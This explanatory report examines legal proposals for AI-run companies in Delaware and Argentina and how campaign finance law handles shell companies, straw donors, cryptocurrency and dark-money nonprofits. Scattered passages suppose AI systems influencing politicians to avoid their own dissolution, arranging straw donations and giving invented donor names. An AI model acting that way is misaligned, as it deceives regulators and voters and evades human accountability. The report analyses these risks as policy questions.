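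Delaware's proposal to let AI run companies as a test is not law. As of 19 November, it had yet to be introduced in the state legislature (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), and Spotlight Delaware expects that to happen in 2027.

The draft rules out both of Bayern's structures for AICs, because an AIC that loses its member dissolves and one AIC cannot be the member of another. It also addresses how to prove fraud when no human intended anything, a problem Bayern had set aside. Under the draft, the law would presume that an AI agent knows any fact it possesses or can derive, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its acts. Such presumptions could matter a great deal because serious campaign finance offences often depend on what the offender knew, although a federal court would not have to adopt Delaware's.

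Its record-keeping rules go well beyond those for an ordinary company. The AI agent must document every action in a signed record. Whoever runs the trial must also keep the business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. If an AIC gave money to a super PAC, those records might show what information the agent had and what it wrote before it paid, which FEC filings do not. But two years is short compared with the five years federal prosecutors have to bring most campaign finance charges.

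The public would see much less. A public certificate must name the AIC's member and state that an AI agent manages the business. But the member is the company that applied to the sandbox, which must be an entity formed in Delaware, so the certificate would name another company rather than a person. Delaware does not require an ordinary LLC to name its owners publicly, so a reporter who looked up the member could find no person's name.

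The draft requires some human names. An applicant must give the committee a contact person and disclose any convictions of its key personnel. The member must give the AIC's registered agent, who accepts legal papers, the name of an individual who can act for it. None of this has to appear on the public certificate, and the draft exempts the sandbox's files from Delaware's freedom of information law, but officials may share the files with federal agencies and grand juries. The FEC could therefore learn things about an AIC that journalists could not, if it had a reason to ask.

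The draft does not mention political donations or lobbying. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, but it would have to keep to a written statement of purpose. A court could dissolve an AIC that strayed outside that statement, so a company set up to sell software might be dissolved for funding election ads. An applicant could propose political work as the purpose, though the committee could refuse. Federal election law would apply in full, because the committee can waive only Delaware's requirements.

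The provision that could do the most for political transparency requires every AIC to have "Artificial Intelligence Company", "A.I.C." or "AIC" in its name. If an AIC gave to a super PAC under that name, anyone searching the FEC's donor records could find the donor and see from its name that software managed it, which no other donor's name in those records shows.

Registering as an AIC would be optional. A business that wanted to hide an AI system's role could register an ordinary LLC, which costs less, needs no committee's approval and has no label. The AIC would make honest experiments easier to study but would not affect those that conceal the AI's role.

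Supporters of a legal form for autonomous businesses think the honest ones are worth having. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that prohibition would fail and push these businesses offshore or onto anonymous networks, whereas a legal form gives courts someone to hold responsible. LoPucki also believes that a single state's ban would fail, but he sees this as the danger rather than a reason to offer these companies a home. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez both have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who has told the state's AI commission that a new type of company would bring in fees. This is much like the charter competition LoPucki described, though so far the form Delaware is proposing is more demanding than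 the LLC it already sells.

TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for safety assessments and details of industry involvement. He also warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. Most of the criticism concerns liability. The member of a properly funded AIC would not normally be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or business outside the stated purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this protection is too generous and poorly justified.

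### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government wants to go further, and on 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Officials promoted the bill as creating a "non-human corporation", but accounts of what that means differ widely. The general counsel of the advisory firm BDO in Argentina told the Buenos Aires Herald that it would be the first law of its kind in the world, and many headlines described companies without people.

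Article 1 of the Argentine government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines a company as "one or more persons" who undertake to contribute to a lawful activity and share in its profits and losses. These persons can be other companies, but the general rule still requires at least one owner. The bill also adds a new type of company with its own rules. The law firm Marval translates its name as "Decentralized Autonomous Operational Company" in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*.

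The most autonomous type of company in Argentina's plan would still depend on people. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), which draws on lawyers' analyses, it could exist without shareholders but would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation and, wherever money-laundering rules apply, a human compliance officer. A director who sets up or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what the system does.

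Someone tracing this company's money would therefore have several people to question. Those people might not be able to explain much, because a representative can sign for a decision without having made it. The promoter's unlimited liability gives at least one person a strong reason to care how the company is set up, but it covers obligations at formation, and a political payment might come years later.

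PYMNTS reports that Milei has said these companies must disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, but a company with no shareholders might have nobody to disclose. The company would also keep its structure on a blockchain, which could help to show that a payment took place but would not explain why the software made it. Delaware's draft would give an investigator more evidence, because it requires the agent's inputs and outputs to be kept.

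The Next Web's account mentions no special rule on political donations. Such a rule would matter because Argentina passed a law in 2019 that let companies give to election campaigns. A separate government bill covers lobbying, and Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Nota del Mensaje N° 178/2026* (2026) presents it as a way to make contacts between officials and private interests public and traceable. Another bill before Congress, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs. Its title includes human responsibility, and its subjects include the identification of real owners.

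The government's bill had not become law by late September 2026, when ABC Color published *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026), a report by the news agency EFE in which experts called the plan an unprecedented leap into the void. According to the legal newspaper Diario Judicial (2026), the hardest legal question is how to attribute intention and responsibility, and how to prove anything, when a business has no human operators. Delaware's presumptions about what an AI agent knows and intends are one attempt to answer it.

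### Harari's warning and Milei's reply

The best-known critic of the Argentine plan is Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*. He made his political argument before the bill, in his 2024 book *Nexus*. He observed that American law already treats corporations as persons with a right to political speech, and asked what would stop an incorporated AI from lobbying and donating to politicians, perhaps to win more rights for AI. An AI that became rich through a company could use the company's money to change the rules that applied to it.

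Harari argued against Milei's bill on the grounds that company law relies on having a human to hold accountable. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company, an early success of limited liability. According to The Next Web, Harari replied that the same company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire, and that Buenos Aires risked becoming a "new Batavia", after the city the Dutch built there.

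Milei replied on 18 June 2026 in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He mainly argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, their victims have more need of a legal entity with assets they can claim. He adds that humans exploit loopholes too, and that nobody proposed abolishing companies after Enron. He attributes the Dutch East India Company's abuses to powers the state gave it, including the right to use military force and make treaties, and says no AI company would have those powers.

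Milei also believes Harari contradicts himself. Harari says that AI will behave recklessly because it cannot go to prison, but also that bankruptcy would be like death to an AI, which would do anything to avoid it. If bankruptcy is that bad for an AI, Milei says, an AI-run firm has more to lose than a human executive and should be especially careful to obey the law.

This argument assumes that obeying the law is the safest way for a company to survive, but influencing the people who write and enforce the law may be safer. A firm that would do anything to avoid dissolution has a strong reason to support politicians who oppose dissolving it, and it could do so legally. The argument also assumes that the AI's survival depends on one company, whereas LoPucki's concern was that the software could move to another.

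Milei's point about assets is a good answer to the fear that nobody will pay for the damage when an AI-run company defrauds or injures someone. It does not address Harari's fear about politics, because lawful donations and lobbying produce no victim with a claim for damages. Milei does not discuss either activity in the statement. He comes closest when he recalls an Isaac Asimov story about a political candidate whom people suspect of being a robot, and who turns out to be tireless and scrupulously honest, and asks, "Why not try with the robot politician?" He then says he worries more about governments than about companies, because only governments hold a monopoly of power and a company is always a step away from irrelevance. But competition limits what a company can charge its customers much more than it limits what a profitable company can spend on elections.

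### Would banning AI personhood help?

Several states have moved in the opposite direction from Delaware. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and much else. The lists suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about campaigns to give rights to rivers and animals as about software.

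These laws would make it harder for a court to declare an AI system a person. A judge might also treat them as evidence that the state's legislature does not want software to have a person's powers, and reject one of Bayern's memberless LLCs for that reason. This is uncertain, because Bayern's method asks a court to recognise only the LLC, not the software, and an LLC is a legal person in Idaho and Utah, as in every other state. Utah has both a ban on AI personhood and a statute that recognises DAOs.

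The bans would not stop an AI system from running an ordinary company through a human owner. The owner forms an LLC, remains its only member, opens the bank account and does whatever the system recommends, or gives it the passwords and stops supervising it. In law, the owner controls the company, so the AI system can operate without legal status of its own. Andon Labs already runs its San Francisco shop much this way.

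A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses the problem more directly, because it would bar AI systems from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers, as well as from being legal persons. A company could comply by giving the title of manager to a human who approves everything the system proposes. To enforce the rule, the state would have to examine how the company made its decisions, and no company register records that information.

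Bayern himself regards an arrangement with a single human owner as unimpressive because it gives the software no real freedom. The owner could rewrite the operating agreement or take the money at any time. This is a serious weakness for a system trying to keep control. For an investigator, it is the most useful fact about the arrangement, because it means somebody could have stopped the payments, though the investigator has to find that person first.

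## Shell companies and straw donors

Campaign reports list the donor of each large gift. Someone who wants to keep their name out of these reports can give through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and is used to hold or pass on money. They can also use a straw donor, who gives another person's money under their own name.

The resulting record can look ordinary. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Foreign Billionaire Seeking Pardon Funneled Millions to Trump Super PAC* describes a complaint the watchdog group filed with the FEC in February 2026. It alleges that Julio Herrera Velutini, a Venezuelan billionaire facing federal charges, gave $3.5 million to the super PAC MAGA Inc. through his daughter. The complaint is only an accusation, but if it is right, the super PAC named the real person who made the payments, and voters still did not learn whose money it was.

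### What a company's papers reveal

To form an LLC in Delaware, someone files a short certificate with the company's name and its registered agent's name and address. An "authorized person" signs it, often an employee of a firm that handles such filings. The certificate need not name an owner or manager, and Delaware LLCs do not file annual reports that would. Florida and California ask LLCs for their managers' names in regular filings, but a manager need not be an owner.

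The District of Columbia has stricter rules, which since 2019 have required companies to name anyone who owns at least 10% of them or can control their operations, according to *What Fresh Hell Can This Be?*, a review of ownership laws in Business Law Today.

An investigator who starts from a company's name in a campaign report may therefore find little more than a date and an address. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that two super PACs backed by AI investors, Think Big and American Mission, had sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that the arrangement improperly hid who was making the ads. This case concerns spending rather than donations, but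 a reporter looking into a corporate donor would find similar records.

### The federal register of owners

Congress tried to fill this gap with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office. A beneficial owner was anyone who held at least 25% of the company or exercised substantial control over it. The company had to give each owner's name, date of birth and address, along with the number and an image of a passport or similar document. Newer companies also had to identify whoever had filed their formation papers.

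Reporting began in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, two Texas courts suspended the requirement nationwide; the Supreme Court lifted one of those orders in January 2025, and the other stayed in force until mid-February. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not penalise American companies or citizens for failing to report. An interim rule later that month exempted them altogether.

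The exemption became permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the final rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). FinCEN will also delete the information it already holds on American companies and on anyone it reasonably believes to be a US person. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, it plans a single deletion, which will not cover information that arrives after 10 February 2027.

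Only companies formed under foreign law that register to do business in a US state or tribal jurisdiction must still report, and they name only their non-American owners. A foreign company owned entirely by Americans therefore files a report that names no owners. Bisanz and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 companies are still covered after the interim rule, while Reinvent Albany's *Confirmation Hochul Veto Has Wrecked Key NYS Anti-Money-Laundering Law* (2026) gives 11,667 and attributes the number to FinCEN. By either count, more than 99.9% of the companies originally covered are now exempt.

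Whether a company must report to FinCEN depends on where it was formed, regardless of who owns it. A Delaware LLC owned entirely by someone in another country reports nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the Treasury's assurance that the exemption does not compromise national security, because a foreigner who wants to keep their ownership of an American company from FinCEN can form the company in the United States.

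Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October 2026 to restore the reporting requirement and stop the deletion. They argue that the Treasury broke the Act by exempting nearly everyone the Act covered, and that the database may hold evidence of unsolved crimes, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). The Act lets the Treasury exempt a class of companies if their reports would neither serve the public interest nor be highly useful to law enforcement. The states' case against the deletion is stronger than Bessent's statement suggests, because an exemption saves small businesses future work, but deleting reports they have already filed saves them very little. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* says that the exemptions remain in force during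 the case and that it is unclear whether FinCEN has started deleting reports.

A federal appeals court upheld the Act itself in December 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to it on the first day of its 2026 term, as MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court* reports. A future Treasury could therefore restore domestic reporting without a new law, but it would have to collect the deleted records again.

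Even in its strongest form, the register would not have identified an AI system, because it recorded individuals. FinCEN assumed in its guidance that at least one individual substantially controlled every company. An ordinary LLC whose owner had handed the bank account to an AI system would have reported the owner, whom investigators could have questioned. An LLC with no members, of the kind Bayern describes, might have had nobody to report. An empty form would have been a reason to look closer, though neither filing would have been public.

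### What New York's law still covers

New York is the only state with a register like the federal one. Its LLC Transparency Act, signed in December 2023, was to collect the same personal details from LLCs formed or doing business in the state. The register is confidential, but investigators can get access through law enforcement requests or a court order. A company that misses its deadline by more than 30 days faces fines of $500 a day.

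New York's law took its definitions from the federal Act and "any regulations promulgated thereunder", so the federal exemption narrowed the state law too. Legislators passed a bill to separate the two, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 19 December 2025. The law now applies only to LLCs formed in another country and authorised to do business in New York, according to Morgan Lewis' *Governor’s Veto Limits NY LLC Transparency Act to Non-US LLCs* (2026). Loeb's *New York LLC Transparency Act Update* (2026) lists the filing deadlines as 31 December 2026 for those registered there before 2026 and 30 days from registration for newer ones.

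For domestic companies, the remaining check is by banks, which must still identify the people behind a company when it opens an account. Investigators can subpoena those records. Since February 2026, however, FinCEN has let banks skip the check when an existing customer opens another account, unless they have reason to doubt the information they hold or their own risk procedures call for it. A bank would therefore have little reason to ask again if the owner later handed the account to an AI system.

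### Whose name the law requires

Two adjacent sections of the U.S. Code apply to hidden donors. Section 30121, *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, bars foreign nationals from giving or spending money, "directly or indirectly", in any federal, state or local election. Section 30122 bans straw donations: "No person shall make a contribution in the name of another person". It also forbids anyone to "knowingly permit his name to be used" for such a contribution, or to knowingly accept one.

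Shell companies and straw donors both depend on who counts as a person. FindLaw's *Person* reproduces the FEC's definition, which covers individuals, partnerships, committees, associations, corporations, unions and "any other organization, or group of persons". A shell company plainly qualifies. Neither this definition nor the general one for federal statutes, in the U.S. Code's *Words denoting number, gender, and so forth*, lists software.

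When one person supplies money and another gives it to a campaign without disclosing where it came from, the supplier is the "true contributor" under the FEC's regulation on straw donations, *Contributions in the name of another; cash contributions*. The regulation is published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

When an LLC donates, its tax status determines whose name goes in the report, according to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*. If the LLC has a single human owner and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the donation is reported under the owner's name. If it is taxed as a partnership, the donation is reported under the names of the LLC and its members, and it counts against each member's limit, currently $3,500 per candidate per election. An LLC taxed as a corporation cannot give to candidates, but it can give unlimited sums to a super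 PAC as a corporate donor.

For years FEC commissioners split 3–3 on whether super PACs had to follow these attribution rules. They settled the question in a case about two LLCs that had each given a super PAC $100,000. Nossaman's *Donors and Super PACs Beware* describes the decision as notice that the FEC would now enforce the rules. A super PAC must therefore report the people behind an LLC's gift unless the LLC counts as a corporation.

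Much of this depends on what the donor tells the committee. An LLC must explain how to attribute its contribution and affirm that it is eligible to contribute. If it does not, the committee meets its duty by sending the LLC a form that asks for this information, according to the FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025). The treasurer does not have to inspect the LLC's tax return or operating agreement.

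### A company with no business: Parnas and Fruman

In May 2018 the super PAC America First Action, which supported President Trump, reported a $325,000 gift from Global Energy Producers LLC. Lev Parnas and Igor Fruman, two Florida businessmen later known as associates of Rudy Giuliani, had formed the company only weeks earlier and presented it as a natural gas business. Federal prosecutors said it had no income or significant assets, and that the money came from a private loan Fruman had taken out against property. When the FEC asked about the gift, the two men said the company was a real business giving its own money.

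Prosecutors uncovered a separate plan to use $1 million from a Russian businessman, Andrey Muraviev, for donations to politicians who might help the partners obtain cannabis licences. Fruman pleaded guilty in 2021 to soliciting a foreign contribution and received a year and a day in prison and a $10,000 fine. A jury convicted Parnas the same year on all six counts, which covered the company's gift, the foreign money and false statements to the FEC. He received 20 months in prison, partly for defrauding investors in another business.

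Global Energy Producers legally existed, and the super PAC reported its name correctly. But the offence concerned the source of the money, and proving it required bank and loan records. An AI system that controlled a similar company would leave such records too, because it would also have to move money into the company before donating it.

The jury could convict Parnas of lying to the FEC because prosecutors could show he knew his statements were false. If an AI system had drafted the same statements and a hired representative had signed them in good faith, prosecutors could still prove that the statements were false, but they would struggle to prove that any person had lied.

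### Colleagues as donors: FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022, owing its customers billions of dollars. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest Democratic donors in that year's midterm elections. Two of his executives also gave large sums, Nishad Singh mostly to Democrats and Ryan Salame mostly to Republicans. Prosecutors said much of the money the two executives donated came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which was spending FTX customers' deposits.

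Alameda sent money to the executives' personal accounts, recording some of it as loans, and the executives gave it to campaigns and committees in their own names. Prosecutors counted more than 300 contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, that were illegal because they used straw donors or corporate money. Prosecutors alleged in a later indictment that Bankman-Fried had taken more than $100 million from customers for political donations.

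Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and received a sentence of seven and a half years in prison. Singh pleaded guilty to the donation scheme and to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and avoided prison. Prosecutors dropped the campaign finance charge against Bankman-Fried because the Bahamas had not agreed to extradite him on it. A jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering in 2023, and he received a 25-year sentence.

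The FTX case is closer than the Parnas case to what AI-controlled giving might look like. Singh testified that other people chose where donations in his name would go, and that he mostly approved the transfers. The FEC's database listed him as the donor, and an AI system could choose the recipients instead with very little change to the paperwork. But the scheme also needed Singh and a colleague to lend their names to millions of dollars in donations, and both pleaded guilty after they were investigated.

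Prison sentences in such cases can be long, though often because the donors committed other crimes too. American Promise's *Campaign Finance Roundup* (2025) reports that Pras Michel, a rapper with the Fugees, received a 14-year sentence. He took money from a Malaysian financier and passed some of it to Barack Obama's 2012 campaign through about 20 straw donors. The jury also convicted him of offences unrelated to the campaign.

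### Could an AI system be the true source?

A company that gives money at an AI's direction is the true contributor, just as it would be if it had followed a human consultant's advice.

It is harder to identify the contributor when an AI system controls the money. No court appears to have ruled on this, so the following is inferred from the text of the rules. The regulation defines the true contributor as "another person", and an AI system is not a person, so the true contributor would be whoever owns the money. If an owner gave an agent a budget and stopped watching, the money is still the owner's, and a report that names the owner as the contributor is correct. If the agent earned the money through a company, the money belongs to the company.

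An AI agent might submit an online donation itself. Under the eCFR's *Contributions by persons other than multicandidate political committees*, an electronic contribution is made when "the contributor authorizes the transaction". An owner who gave an agent standing permission to donate has probably authorised any donation it makes within that permission. Federal law on electronic contracts similarly accepts agreements made by an "electronic agent" if its acts are legally attributable to the person it acts for. If the agent had no permission to make political donations, the owner could fairly argue that the donation was never theirs, and the campaign would probably have to return it.

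If an AI system sent company money to a human and asked them to donate it in their own name, the ban on straw donations would fit the case well. The company legally counts as a person and supplied the money, so it is the true contributor, and the human is a straw donor. This should hold even if no employee knew about the arrangement.

The rules are hardest to apply when no legal person seems to own the money. Suppose people send tokens to a cryptocurrency wallet that only an AI system can open, and the system pays someone to make a donation. A defence lawyer could argue that no "person" other than the donor provided the money. A court would probably reject this argument and treat whoever set up or ran the system as the owner, or the victim if the system had stolen the money. This is a guess, based on the assumption that judges would avoid an absurd result, and the text of the rules does not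 guarantee it.

Bayern's companies raise a similar problem, because the attribution rules assign an LLC's gift to its members and a memberless LLC has none. If two LLCs own each other, the rules attribute the gift back and forth between them and never reach a human. If such companies were taxed as partnerships, they could not truthfully tell a committee which people to name, which should lead a careful treasurer to refuse the gift. If they were taxed as corporations, a super PAC would only need to report the companies' own names.

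The FEC considered a simpler case in advisory opinion *AO 2009-02*, where it decided that election spending by an LLC with one owner, Nicolas Hanauer, should follow the rules for individuals. Hanauer was also the company's sole manager, so he both owned the money and decided how to spend it. But the attribution rule mentions only ownership, so it would apply equally to a company whose single owner let an AI system make every decision.

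The FEC has had one chance to say how its rules apply to AI, in 2024, when it declined to write new ones about AI in campaign ads. Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum said of the ban on impersonating candidates that "the statute is technology neutral" (State and Federal Communications, 2024). If the same principle applied to donations, a straw donation arranged by software would still be a straw donation, but the FEC would still need to find a person to hold responsible.

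### Software abroad and foreign money

The election statute takes its test for whether a company is foreign from FARA. The definition in OpenJurist's *22 USC 611* treats a company as American if it was formed under US law and "has its principal place of business within the United States". The location of a company's computers is not part of the test, so a company that meets both conditions counts as American even if it rents servers in Finland.

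It is less clear whether a company run entirely by software is foreign, and the answer again has to be inferred. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 case about which courts can hear a lawsuit, the Supreme Court placed a corporation's principal place of business where its officers direct and control it. A company with no officers has no such place. Its lawyers could argue that it is American because its bank account, customers and registered agent are. An opponent could argue that the company is directed from wherever its servers are, in which case a Delaware LLC run from servers abroad might be foreign and barred from donating. The first argument looks better, since a cloud provider can move software between countries in minutes and a company's nationality should not change with it.

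A foreign national also may not "directly or indirectly participate in the decision-making process" of a company about its election spending, under the eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*. The FEC applied this rule to Barry Zekelman, a Canadian steel executive whose American business gave $1.75 million to America First Action in 2018. He and his companies agreed to pay $975,000. According to Political Law Briefing, none of the money appeared to come from abroad, and the FEC held that it was no defence that a US citizen had the final say over the gifts.

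A Canadian who takes part in such a decision therefore breaks the law, but an AI system that makes the whole decision probably does not, because the rule covers foreign individuals and organisations, not software. This would hold even if a foreign company built the model, because selling or releasing a model does not amount to joining a customer's discussions about donations. If the developer had trained the model to favour particular candidates, "indirectly participate" could reasonably cover that, but an investigator would have to prove that someone at the developer had intended it.

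The FEC tells campaigns to watch for signs that a donor is foreign, such as using a foreign passport, giving a foreign address, paying from a foreign bank or living abroad. A campaign that sees such a sign and makes no reasonable inquiry is treated as knowing that the money was foreign. It can protect itself by obtaining a copy of the donor's valid US passport, unless it actually knows that the money is foreign. None of the listed signs concerns who decided to give, or whether the decision was made by a person or an AI system.

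### Who would be liable?

The law cannot punish an AI system, so liability has to fall on a company or a person. The straw donor faces the greatest legal risk. Anyone who knowingly gives someone else's money in their own name has broken the law, and mistaking the software that instructed them for a human is no defence.

The company that supplied the money could face a civil penalty even if nobody there knew about the donation, because the ban on making a straw donation does not contain the word "knowingly". Criminal charges, however, require a knowing and wilful violation, and courts normally determine what a company knew from what its employees knew. If no employee knew, a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the system's records as the company's knowledge. Delaware's draft law would allow this, but federal law does not clearly do so.

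Federal criminal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit an offence, so an owner who told an AI system to hide donations would be as guilty as one who told a human assistant to do it. If the owner had only stopped paying attention, they would probably escape criminal charges, because carelessness is not wilful.

Developers and consultants are less directly involved in a straw donation. The FEC's rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), banned knowingly helping someone make one. The FEC removed that ban in 2023 after a federal court found that the agency had gone beyond the statute. General criminal law still applies to people who deliberately help others break the law, and the foreign-money rule separately bans "substantial assistance". A developer who supplied a general-purpose model and knew nothing of the donation would be hard to hold liable under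 any of these rules.

### Cryptocurrency gifts

Campaigns can accept cryptocurrency. In a 2014 advisory opinion, the FEC allowed a political committee to take up to $100 in bitcoin from each donor. The committee's plan required donors to give their name, address, occupation and employer, and to affirm that they owned the bitcoin and were not foreign nationals. Committees have since accepted much larger amounts. They report each gift at its dollar value on the day they receive it, and the usual contribution limits apply. In 2024 the investors Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss each sent a Trump fundraising committee more bitcoin than the law allowed, and the committee returned the excess.

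The identity rules for a cryptocurrency donation are the same as for a cheque, but the supporting evidence can be weaker. A cheque or a transfer from an American exchange comes from a customer whose identity the bank or exchange has checked. If the donation comes from a wallet not held at an exchange, the committee has only a wallet address and the name the donor typed, and the address does not prove that the wallet belongs to that person.

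An AI system needs the least human help when it donates cryptocurrency, because it can create its own wallet. It would still have to give a donor's name, and any name it gave would be false. Using a real person's name would break the straw donor ban. If it invented a name, the committee would report a donor who doesn't exist, but no one would notice without trying to find that person. The public ledger partly makes up for this because it keeps every transfer indefinitely, so an investigator who later links the wallet to an exchange account can trace the money to a customer of the exchange.

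Nobody may give a federal candidate or committee more than $100 in physical cash, and a committee may keep only $50 of an anonymous cash gift for campaign use. The FEC treats cryptocurrency as a gift in kind, like shares, so the cash limit does not apply to it.

### Small online donations

Most small donors give through ActBlue, which serves Democrats, or WinRed, which serves Republicans. A donor enters a name, address and card number and confirms that they are an American citizen or permanent resident and are using their own money. The card company can check that the card is valid and that the address matches, but not whether the cardholder typed the details.

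AI agents can already carry out most of the steps in an online political donation. In *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*, Hodges (2025) described asking OpenAI's agent to give $50 to a Democratic Senate candidate. The agent found the candidate's ActBlue page, selected the amount and handed control back to him at the form for personal details. He completed the donation with a temporary card number from his bank. Hodges thought that an agent already logged in to ActBlue could go further on its own. OpenAI probably made the agent stop there as a precaution, not because it was unable to continue, and agents have improved a great deal since.

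The $200 threshold in the eCFR's *Uniform reporting of receipts* keeps many small donors' names out of campaigns' own reports. ActBlue and WinRed fill much of this gap because they pass gifts on to campaigns and list even small ones in their own FEC reports. Outsiders can search these reports for odd patterns, such as hundreds of donations from one address. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to investigate straw and foreign donations through online platforms, singling out ActBlue. Democrats called the order an attack on their fundraising.

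Contribution limits make straw donors a poor route for large sums, with or without AI. Moving $3.5 million to one candidate for one election would take 1,000 straw donors giving the maximum of $3,500 each, while a super PAC can take the same amount from a single donor. Each straw donor would need a name and a means of payment, and anyone who knew the money was not their own would be committing an offence and could report the scheme.

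## Nonprofits and super PACs that hide where election money comes from

A nonprofit can legally keep a donor's name out of campaign reports, even when the donor gives tens of millions of dollars at a time. Straw donors, by contrast, break the law and may later have to explain where the money came from.

### From donor to nonprofit to super PAC

Suppose a donor wants to spend $5 million on a Senate race without voters learning her name. She gives the money to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which keeps her name in its private records. The nonprofit gives $5 million to a super PAC, which buys ads. The super PAC must report its donors, so it lists the nonprofit, with the correct date and amount. A reporter who uses public records to trace the money behind the ads can identify the nonprofit but not the original donor.

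Every filing in this chain can be accurate. Whether the chain is legal depends on what the donor and the nonprofit agreed. A nonprofit that passes on someone else's money under its own name is an illegal straw donor, but one that raises money for its general work and then decides to support a super PAC is giving its own money. Outsiders seldom see the conversations that would show which happened.

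Investigators have sometimes proved that groups hid the source of election money. Campaign Legal Center's *Supplemental Complaint* (2026), about a Kentucky primary, cites two cases. The American Conservative Union, a 501(c)(4), passed $1.71 million to a super PAC and agreed in 2017, with others involved, to pay a $350,000 penalty. Joseph Fuentes-Fernandez, a political operative, admitted setting up two nonprofits to send money to a super PAC he ran, and was sentenced to 14 months in prison.

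A nonprofit that exists mainly to influence elections is also supposed to register as a political committee and name its donors. Some nonprofits appear to do little besides try to influence elections. Sludge (2026), an investigative news outlet, reports that two nonprofits formed in late 2023, Ardleigh and Condorcet, have no public website and no visible activity other than donating to political committees. Both use the home address of the same Republican consultant.

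The four main super PACs tied to party leaders in Congress each have a sister nonprofit for donors who want to stay hidden, according to the Brennan Center's *Dark Money from Shadow Parties Is Booming in Congressional Elections* (2024). Those nonprofits had given their super PACs $182 million by the end of September 2024. For the next election cycle, Issue One's *Top super PACs raise nearly $200 million and counting from secret donors* (2026) counted $197.7 million between January 2025 and June 2026.

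### Ads that stay out of FEC reports

Massoglia (2025), in *Dark Money Hit a Record High of $1.9 Billion*, counted $1.9 billion in dark money in the 2024 federal elections across four routes that the Brennan Center tracks. The largest route was gifts to super PACs. The previous record, from 2020, was $1 billion.

| Route | Amount in the 2024 cycle | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to super PACs | $1.3 billion | Super PACs' reports to the FEC |
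| Online ads | $315 million | Sales data that large platforms release voluntarily |
| Television ads | $242 million | Commercial tracking of broadcasts, analysed by the Wesleyan Media Project |
| Direct spending reported to the FEC | $43 million | The nonprofits' own reports |

The last row is small because nonprofits can design ads that they don't have to report. An ad that tells people to "vote for" or "vote against" a candidate counts as election spending at any time and in any medium. An ad that praises or attacks a candidate without those explicit words counts if it runs on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, but it never counts online.

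A television ad that attacks a senator's record and asks viewers to call her office does not appear in FEC reports if it runs in August. It does appear if it runs on the same channel in October, but not if the sponsor moves it to YouTube that month.

Some groups follow this calendar closely. One Nation is the sister nonprofit of the Senate Leadership Fund, the Republicans' Senate super PAC. It ran 3,700 television spots in Wisconsin between 14 August 2024, the day after the state's primary, and 3 September, just before the 60-day window opened. The spots cost nearly $4 million, and One Nation reported none of that spending to the FEC, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Dark Money on TV in the 2024 Elections* (2025). The Senate Leadership Fund started its own ads on 3 September, and One Nation's last ads anywhere ran the next day. Over the cycle, One Nation gave the super PAC more than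 $63 million.

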